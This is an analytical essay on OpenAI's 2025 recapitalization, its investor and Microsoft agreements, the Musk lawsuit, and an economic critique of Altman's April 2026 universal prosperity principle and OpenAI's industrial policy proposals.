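Under the old rules, any profit above an investor's cap went to the nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the first investors' 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. An investment growing more slowly than that would never catch up with its cap, so the nonprofit's claim had already become weaker than it looked in 2019.

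Besides removing the cap, OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

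The business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. All these owners hold the same type of stock, with no cap on returns.

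Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, almost ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested. An investor whose returns were capped at five times its investment could have collected at most $69 billion on the same amount, though Microsoft's own cap may have been different.

The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI describes the extra stake only as "significant" and says it will be larger the further the price exceeds the tenfold threshold.

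The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, and it alone appoints the company's directors, so its control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of its control, but 74% is the share of the company that others own, and those owners do not choose the board.

### Money that depended on the change

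SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) called massive computing power "essential" and described the company's investment as in line with the Stargate data center project. SoftBank agreed to pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. But the December payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its owners, so the recapitalization meant replacing the capped returns.

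Investors in an earlier round had set a similar condition. Gioino reported that the $6.6 billion they provided in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline, and SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment on December 26. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the company's stake at about 11% after that payment.

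Together, the two conditions affected $26.6 billion, which would pay for about half a gigawatt at Stargate's cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. That is a small part of the buildout, and OpenAI's larger problem was the money it still had to raise.

A cap on returns most reduces the expected value of an investment that will probably fail but might pay back many times the amount invested. Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion, with a 70% chance of losing it all, a 20% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of getting back ten times as much. Without a cap, the average result is $14 billion (20% of $20 billion plus 10% of $100 billion). A fivefold cap cuts the best result to $50 billion and the average to $9 billion, which is less than the investor put in. A cap of 100 times the investment would not affect any of these results, so only a low cap would deter this investor.

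High caps, on the other hand, leave less for the nonprofit. Each dollar invested under a fivefold cap entitles the investor to up to five dollars before the nonprofit receives any excess. On those terms, the $110 billion round of February 2026 would have added up to $550 billion in claims to those of earlier investors. At the scale OpenAI was planning by 2025, a cap low enough to leave the nonprofit a large excess could easily have been too low to attract the money.

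Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter, writing that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but did not in a world with many successful AI companies. This doesn't explain why investors cared, because a cap costs them little if competition rules out enormous profits. They may have disliked the complexity of individually negotiated limits, but the conditions they set suggest that at least some thought the caps might one day cost them money.

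Ordinary shares are also easier to sell to the public. O'Brien (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

### A capped return compared with a fixed share

Taylor (2025), the chairman of OpenAI's board, made the company's case for the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone*. He argued that the Foundation's shares gain value as the company succeeds, which lets the Foundation spend more on philanthropy. The Foundation also has a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas under the old rules it might have waited many years for any excess profit. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI.

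Critics such as Not For Private Gain objected to removing the cap because the cap would have sent most of the gains from an extraordinary success to a charity. Both sides can be right, depending on how much the company is worth and how large the capped claims are.

Suppose that investors and employees have capped claims of $500 billion, for instance because they put in $50 billion with an average cap of ten times. They collect this amount before the nonprofit gets anything. Under the new rules, the Foundation owns 26% from the start. Assume also that the company is worth the same under both sets of rules, that its owners receive the full value at once, that OpenAI issues no more shares, and that the warrant pays nothing. Then:

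nonprofit's amount under the cap = company value − capped claims, or zero if the claims are larger

Foundation's amount with a fixed share = 26% × company value

The table also includes a case in which the same $50 billion has an average cap of 100 times, which produces $5 trillion in claims.

| Company value | Capped return, $500 billion in claims | Capped return, $5 trillion in claims | Fixed share of 26% |
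|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With $500 billion in claims, the two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when the company is worth about $676 billion. Above that value, the cap is better for the nonprofit. With $5 trillion in claims, the break-even value is about $6.8 trillion. The actual total of claims depended on caps that OpenAI had negotiated privately, so outsiders can't calculate the exact break-even value.

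The fixed share is therefore a kind of insurance for the Foundation, which has a valuable stake even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. In return, the Foundation gives up most of the gains if AI makes the company as rich as its founders once imagined. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the other owners would have $3.7 trillion, compared with $500 billion under the lower set of capped claims. The warrant would return some of this to the Foundation if OpenAI's value became very high. To match the cap at $10 trillion, though, it would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 95% if capped claims were $500 billion, or to 50% if they were $5 trillion.

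OpenAI's best reply is to dispute the assumption that the company is worth the same with or without the cap. If the cap had kept it at $500 billion, and ordinary shares let it grow to $5 trillion, the Foundation would have $1.3 trillion instead of nothing. But the difference in growth has to be large for this argument to work. With $500 billion in capped claims, a company worth $2 trillion would have given the nonprofit $1.5 trillion, more than the Foundation's fixed share of a $5 trillion company.

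New fundraising also changes the comparison, because it adds claims under a cap and reduces the Foundation's percentage under ordinary shares. The February 2026 round gave new investors about 13% of the company. If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22.6%. But that smaller stake would have been worth about $190 billion, because investors valued the company much more highly than in October.

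### The attorneys general and the critics

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. OpenAI accepted conditions that mostly concern safety and control, and in return neither attorney general objected to the recapitalization.

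When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company must also report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission and give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff free of charge.

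Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and representations, including its representation that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Neither attorney general set a minimum for the Foundation's future stake or required the company to share its profits more widely or to make AI cheap.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Jennings could cite its powers to replace directors and stop releases. The nonprofit's board had also used its power once, when it fired Altman in November 2023. But Altman was back within days, and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).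 Weissman overstated the point, but the episode gives little assurance that a future board would act firmly.

Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also to serve on the company's board. OpenAI defended this as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general required that within a year one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board, which would still leave six people overseeing decisions they had helped make. California also required annual training on the duties of people who serve on both boards.

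Critics also worried that the mission would lose legal force. The old company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The new company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security. They can weigh it against shareholders' returns when deciding on prices, free access and spending on data centers. This discretion matters more for sharing prosperity than the safety conditions do. OpenAI answers that the company has the same mission as the Foundation, and that the Foundation can replace directors who neglect it.

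Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that enforcement would pass from the attorneys general to shareholders with their own interests. California's agreement partly addresses this concern. Attorney General Bonta can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. This gives the attorney general time to object but doesn't give him a veto, and the Foundation's board may still decide to give up its Class N stock.

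Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor whom Gioino quoted, objected more narrowly to OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement. He thought this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The conditions address much of this concern, because California required a separate safety duty in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

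### The Microsoft agreements

Microsoft backed the recapitalization in an agreement that committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services (OpenAI, 2025). Under the agreement, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing power, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy from other companies. Six days later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

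The recapitalization also changed what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Not For Private Gain had warned that the restructuring would abandon OpenAI's commitment that AGI would belong exclusively to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

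The companies revised the agreement on April 27, 2026, a day after Altman published the universal prosperity principle. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company (OpenAI, 2026). In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

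OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* put at 20%. These payments now run through 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, but their total is capped, reportedly at $38 billion, according to Particle News. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Internal projections cited by Senator Warren have OpenAI earning that much from 2026 through 2028. If the cap covers those years and the projections hold, the payments could stop about two years early.

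Six months after removing the caps on its investors' profits, OpenAI had secured a limit on the amount it owed one of those investors. The company keeps the savings and can use them to pay for data centers or benefit shareholders. The Foundation gains from the savings in proportion to its stake.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, went to court to try to reverse its turn toward profit. He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court in California a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

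Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable work. A complete victory could therefore have undone the recapitalization, which OpenAI had finished before the trial.

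OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk had known this, and that he sued because he could not control the company. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so he had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI down, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI made the promise. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide that question, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

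The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland in April and May. Musk told the jurors that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that he had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more control, and that OpenAI's founders thought no single person should control AGI.

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to the public. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never decided whether Microsoft had helped with a breach of trust, or whether Musk's own conduct should have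 counted against him.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His companies separately sued OpenAI and Apple, accusing them of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. That competition case does not address who should own OpenAI or what it owes the nonprofit. Apple settled in September. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

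## April 2026: what the universal prosperity principle says

When Altman published OpenAI's five principles on April 26, 2026, the company had ordinary shareholders and contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The universal prosperity principle is four sentences long. In it, Altman expresses a wish, makes a forecast, sets out a plan, and then explains OpenAI's own conduct.

### The text

Altman begins by saying that OpenAI wants a future where "everyone can have an excellent life". He doesn't define an excellent life.

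He then predicts that if everyone gets easy-to-use AI with "a lot of compute power", people will find new ways to create value and greatly improve life for everyone, especially through new science. As in his May 2024 post, users create the prosperity and OpenAI supplies the tools. But value that some people create does not automatically reach everyone else. For example, a drug that researchers discover with AI helps only the patients who can get it.

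The third sentence partly deals with that problem. Altman believes that for prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared", governments "may need to consider new economic models", and "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure" and develop technology to push its cost "way down". He is much firmer about building infrastructure than about redistribution, since a government could consider new models without adopting any.

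Altman's claim about cost covers only AI infrastructure, not the prices OpenAI charges. OpenAI could halve the cost of a chip-hour, leave its list prices alone and keep the difference without contradicting the principle. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came closer to discussing prices about two weeks later. He told Axios (2026) that the company aimed to build an intelligence "that's accessible, that's cheap and that's abundant", but he gave no figure.

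In the last sentence, Altman attributes the decisions that "look weird" to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". He lists the compute purchases, vertical integration, and the push for data centers all around the world. The list ends with "and much more", so the explanation could cover almost any decision.

Altman doesn't say in the principle how far costs should fall or by when, and he sets OpenAI no duties, even if costs don't fall. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could show that the company had broken the principle. Statements of values are often this loose, but Altman uses this one to explain contracts that do have amounts and dates.

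The other four principles are democratization (keeping power over AI out of a few hands), empowerment (letting people use AI for their own goals), resilience (preparing society for AI's risks) and adaptability (changing course as OpenAI learns). Under adaptability, Altman says he is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will remain very important, but he can imagine periods when OpenAI has to trade some empowerment for more resilience. That would also affect prosperity, because if OpenAI restricted its strongest models for safety, fewer people would have the tools he expects them to use to create value.

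### From data centers to an excellent life

Altman leaves some of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it has six steps.

| Step | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adds capacity | Suppliers can turn money into working data centers | Shortages of power, chips or electricians; lenders who lose confidence |
| Scale, learning and new technology lower unit cost | Savings outweigh any rise in the price of power, land and parts | A rush of orders that bids up those prices; chips that stand idle |
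| Lower cost becomes lower prices | Rivals force sellers to pass on savings, or a seller chooses to | Few sellers; pressure to recover training costs or reward shareholders |
| Low prices give wide access | Price is the main thing keeping people out | No internet connection, no training, or limits on the best models |
| Access lets people create value | AI makes people's own work worth more | AI does the work instead, or customers use it themselves |
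| Public policy spreads the value | Governments can tax the gains and agree on how to share them | Profits that move abroad; political deadlock |

Access may be the easiest step in Altman's argument to overrate. A translator with a free AI model can work much faster, but so can every other translator, and many clients will stop hiring translators. The clients gain and the translator may lose, even though both have the same access. Altman's argument depends on public policy to handle cases like this, but he describes policy more vaguely than any other part.

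Since better software can also make AI cheaper, the case for the buildout depends on whether construction itself lowers costs.

### The learning curve

Large orders can cut costs through scale, because a manufacturer spreads fixed expenses such as chip design over more units. They can also do so through learning. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning: as an industry produces more, it gains experience, which it uses to improve the technology and so lower its costs.

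Under Wright's law, the standard form of this idea, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means everything produced so far, not one year's production. The percentage is the learning rate:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51% of the starting cost. If that rate applied to Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, three doublings would cut the cost to about $25.6 billion per gigawatt. Engineers often write the same curve as Y = aXᵇ, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does. Here Y is the unit cost, X is cumulative output and a is the cost of the first unit. The learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ, so a rate of 20% means b is about −0.32.

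Three doublings bring cumulative output to eight times its original level. An industry that has built 10 gigawatts needs another 10 for its first doubling, but another 40 for its third. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) points out that if production stops growing, each doubling takes longer than the last and the yearly decline in cost approaches zero.

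The effect of an order also depends on whose output counts. Suppose the whole industry has built 100 gigawatts and OpenAI orders another 10. That is about 0.14 of a doubling, which lowers costs by about 3% at a 20% learning rate. For a chip that only OpenAI uses, a single large order could double cumulative output several times. The learning argument is therefore stronger for the chips OpenAI is designing with Broadcom than for Nvidia systems that its competitors also buy.

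Moore's law describes progress over time, while Wright's law describes progress with production. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* notes that both can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially, in which case a chart of falling costs can't show whether production caused the fall. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, according to research cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Specialized features, such as doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, brought up to a further tenfold improvement. Those features came from better design, though chipmakers pay for design partly out of sales.

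If chips improve at the same rate whatever OpenAI does, waiting to buy them saves money. A buyer who waits two years gets twice the computing power for the same price. OpenAI could still have good reasons to buy now, such as customers it can't serve. But it would have to show that its orders speed up progress to justify buying early as a way of making AI cheap. Altman mentions both construction and new technology, but doesn't estimate how much either contributes.

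### Why total spending can rise as unit cost falls

Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than unit cost falls. If a company uses 100 units of compute at $1 each, it spends $100. If the cost falls to 50 cents and the company uses 300 units, it spends $150. Economists use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. William Stanley Jevons described the effect for coal in the nineteenth century.

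Spending on the largest machines rose while chips were improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025, after inflation, or about 47-fold over six years. Developers wanted bigger models in those years, so cheaper computation may not have caused the increase.

*State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Overall demand responded little to price, but use of some cheap, fast models rose sharply as their token costs fell.

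Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, used about 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Token prices would have had to fall by about 65% to keep the cost of a request the same. Quality-adjusted prices did fall, but the paper's estimates of how price affects tokens per request range from slightly negative to slightly positive. The agents may have used more tokens because people gave them harder work.

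OpenAI's bills could therefore keep growing even if the buildout makes each chip-hour much cheaper. Users would still benefit because they'd get more AI, but OpenAI's finances would look less weird only if revenue grew faster than spending.

When lower prices raise total demand only a little, sellers also have a reason not to pass on their savings. If they all cut prices by half and customers use only 20% more, combined revenue falls by 40%. A single company may still cut its prices to win customers from the others, so users depend on competition to get lower prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) links the faster price cuts after May 2024 to competition. The paper's measure of market concentration fell over three years from about the level of a market with two equal companies to that of a market with five. But prices of flagship models showed no clear downward trend.

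### Vertical integration

A company integrates vertically when it takes over stages of production that it would otherwise leave to suppliers or customers. OpenAI makes models and the ChatGPT app, and it has moved into chip design and data centers. Altman's reasons for integrating are to lower costs and make the technology easier to use.

One saving comes from the supplier's profit margin. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $25,000. A company that makes its own saves $15,000 per chip but has to pay for the design. If the design costs $1.5 billion, the company breaks even at 100,000 chips, so integration makes more sense for a very large buyer. OpenAI won't save the whole margin, because Broadcom also expects a profit. It may gain more by designing chips and models together, leaving out features that its models don't need.

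These savings come with less freedom to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a merger between a model developer and a company that uses the model in its products. The merged company no longer pays an internal license fee, so adapting the model becomes more worthwhile. But if it has to use its own model, it can't switch to a competitor's that may be cheaper to adapt. OpenAI would face a similar choice if another company's chips overtook its own. Its agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon reduce that risk.

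Integration can also increase market power. OpenAI sells access to its models to app developers and competes with some of them through ChatGPT. Such a provider can hold a competitor back without charging it more, for instance by serving its requests slowly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models the incentive to do this. That incentive is strongest when a developer has built its product around one AI model's features, and weaker when switching is easy. The paper's basic analysis assumes only one provider, so it probably overstates the danger in a market with several.

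Making technology easier to use can add to this power, because people are reluctant to leave products that work well together. Low costs can also add to it, if a company sets prices so low that new competitors stay away. Customers benefit while the low prices last, but OpenAI has less reason to keep passing on savings once it has fewer competitors. The democratization principle commits OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power, yet Altman sets no limit on how far the company itself may integrate.

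### "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

Altman doesn't name any new economic models in the principle, but OpenAI had suggested several in a paper published 20 days earlier, on April 6. The 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", contains more than two dozen proposals for a world approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they use AI themselves. OpenAI admitted that the gains might end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reported.

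The largest proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compared it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, but OpenAI didn't say how much. It also didn't propose a rate or payout, as Altman's 2021 plan did.

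OpenAI also expects AI to shrink the wages that governments tax to pay for programs such as Social Security. It suggested relying more on capital taxes, including "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income taxes and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI*, 2026). It also floated taxes on automated labor and incentives for companies that keep and retrain their workers.

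OpenAI proposed that unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash assistance increase automatically when measures of job displacement pass a preset threshold, then shrink again as conditions improve. Benefits such as health insurance and pensions would be tied to the person instead of the job. The automatic trigger would let aid increase in a crisis without waiting for lawmakers, but they would still have to agree in advance on the threshold and the money.

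Employers and unions would also test a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if productivity held up. That raises hourly pay by 25% compared with a 40-hour week, so output per hour must also rise by 25% for the employer to get the same work for the same wages.

Other proposals match the parts of the principle about access and infrastructure. Under a "Right to AI", governments would treat access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity, and offer some of it free or cheaply. They would also help expand the power grid, and data centers would "pay their own way on energy" so that households would not subsidize them.

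### How people received the paper

Altman presented the ideas as unfinished. "Some will be good. Some will be bad," he told Allen and VandeHei (2026) in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*. They read the paper as partly corporate strategy, an attempt to influence regulation before it affected the company.

In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said that governments really were behind and that the paper deserved serious attention, but she also called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the outcome. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, thought the ideas were right but old, and said OpenAI had not supplied "real mechanisms" for carrying them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that such large changes would not happen without hard political work, and called the paper "comms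 work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

The Public Wealth Fund is an example of what Feliz meant. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, objected that AI companies' contributions would be voluntary. In the sentence he quotes, OpenAI says only that policymakers and companies should "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund", which doesn't settle whether contributions would be voluntary. In July, Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman was suggesting a figure of 5% of leading AI companies' shares.

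A 5% stake in OpenAI at its February valuation of $840 billion would be worth $42 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, it would distribute about $1.7 billion, or roughly $7 for each of 250 million adults. Stakes in other companies would add to this, and AI companies may become far more valuable. But Prospect noted that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing 5% of that would take $600 billion a year, which would require a $15 trillion fund at the same payout rate.

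Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, warned that the fund would tie social programs to the AI industry's success. Fortune (2026) later asked what would happen to such a fund if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable. A partial answer to both is that the fund pays most if AI replaces many workers and makes its owners rich, which is when people most need the money. If AI disappoints, the fund does badly, but fewer people lose their jobs to AI.

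The danger is that AI replaces many workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. That is quite possible if AI becomes as cheap as Altman hopes, because low prices benefit users at shareholders' expense. So OpenAI's plan to include businesses that adopt AI makes sense, because some of the gains would go to them. It would help less if competition drove down those businesses' profits too.

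In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) took a free-market view, praising the portable benefits and the energy expansion but arguing that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and innovation. He cited research that associates higher corporate taxes with less research spending and fewer patents. This harm has to be weighed against what the taxes would pay for. A tax limited to unusually high AI profits might do less harm, though it would be hard to define. Nicastro also thought that the $1.48 trillion in debt of state and local pension plans showed that governments manage money poorly. The comparison is weak because pension plans promise fixed benefits, while a fund that pays out only what it earns can't build up that kind of debt.

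Critics on the other side doubted that OpenAI wanted its own proposals to become law. Salvaggio pointed to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that included audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2026 paper also calls for audits and incident reporting, as well as wider access to AI. Salvaggio acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected to the details or to regulation by a single state, so its opposition doesn't prove that it rejected a public cluster.

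Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI raised a more current conflict. He thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, but noted that the political action committee Leading the Future was working against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the committee's biggest donor.

The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* observed that a Right to AI would also bring OpenAI more paying customers. A policy can help both a company and the public, but OpenAI's stake in this one makes the terms important, such as whether people could use the subsidy with any provider. Nemitz noticed that the paper never mentions antitrust enforcement, which matters because OpenAI is integrating vertically and its promise of cheap AI depends on competition.

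Lehane told Axios in May that AI companies could "get crushed by bad politics" if they didn't find ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska does with oil revenue. A company worried about this has a reason to support sharing even if the company isn't generous, but perhaps only as much as it needs to calm the public.

OpenAI replied mainly by paying other people to examine the ideas. More than 400 people and organizations responded to its call for proposals. On August 17 it announced grants for 14 projects, totaling $1 million plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI invited the recipients to challenge assumptions, "including ours", but did not address the complaints about lobbying.

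The recipients come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the balance between taxes on labor and capital. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways of spreading assets. The Progressive Policy Institute will design an insurance scheme that pays out when an entire occupation changes. Each project runs for six months, with results due in 2027.

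## The reading that the principle justifies decisions already taken

OpenAI had already signed its largest contracts for computing power when Altman explained them in the universal prosperity principle. Several journalists therefore read the document, correctly, as a defense of what the company was already doing. Most of them did not write that Altman made up the reason later, or that it had little to do with the purchases, though readers could easily infer either from the criticism.

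### What the commentators wrote

*Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, from the AI news site The Decoder, is the clearest version of this reading. It says the principles "also serve as a rationale for some of OpenAI's more unconventional business moves". The article does not accuse Altman of inventing the rationale, and its examples are ones Altman himself gives: large compute purchases despite modest revenue, vertical integration, and data centers around the world.

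The Decoder's sharper criticism was about power. Altman begins the document with a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". The Decoder noticed that he never offers a market of many competing providers as an alternative. He promises people access, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as spreading power. Someone with access to a single company's AI may do a great deal with it, but the company decides what it costs, which requests to refuse and when to retire a model. Users who can switch to a competitor have some protection against those decisions.

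Seven months later, OpenAI filled the gap on competition, at least in words. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

In *Altman*, a short article for Sherwood News, Keegan took the sentence about weird decisions as a response to public unease over data centers. Keegan also suggested that OpenAI might be defending its choice to show advertising, since ads can pay for a generous free service while competitors such as Anthropic keep their best tools for paying customers. Keegan offered this as only one interpretation, and Altman doesn't mention advertising in the principles.

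According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Altman suggested that huge data centers might seem to contradict a decentralized future. That goes beyond what he wrote, which was that the purchases look weird because revenue is small. Heise directed its suspicion at the democratization principle, which it thought could be a reaction to political pressure and looming regulation.

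TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* looked at the tone of the whole document. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but TechRadar thought this was perhaps more about the company's "willingness to justify decisions publicly". It found the principles so flexible that they gave OpenAI more freedom to act than before.

Other coverage compared the document with OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that mentions of AGI had fallen from 12 to two and that the emphasis had moved toward competitiveness and infrastructure. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quoted the "weird" sentence without calling it a justification, but noted that the new document has no equivalent of the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that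 came close to AGI first. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts would find that promise very expensive to keep. If OpenAI's business shaped any part of the document, it more likely led to this omission than to the prosperity principle.

Jeff Jarvis's blog post *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists* attacks Altman's reasoning rather than his motives. It objects that he jumps to the conclusion that he will build AGI, and from there to universal prosperity and the infrastructure it supposedly requires.

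*Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) is about safety and accountability, not about whether the prosperity principle justifies earlier decisions. The day before the principles appeared, Altman had apologized to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI had not alerted the police when it banned the account of a future mass shooter. Harvey thought the principles were at least specific enough for outsiders to judge OpenAI by. That is too generous to the prosperity principle, which has no amounts or dates.

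Four days after Altman's post, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson criticized OpenAI's spending as "pharaonic" in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), but she didn't mention the principles. Her column is evidence about why OpenAI buys compute, not about why Altman published the principles.

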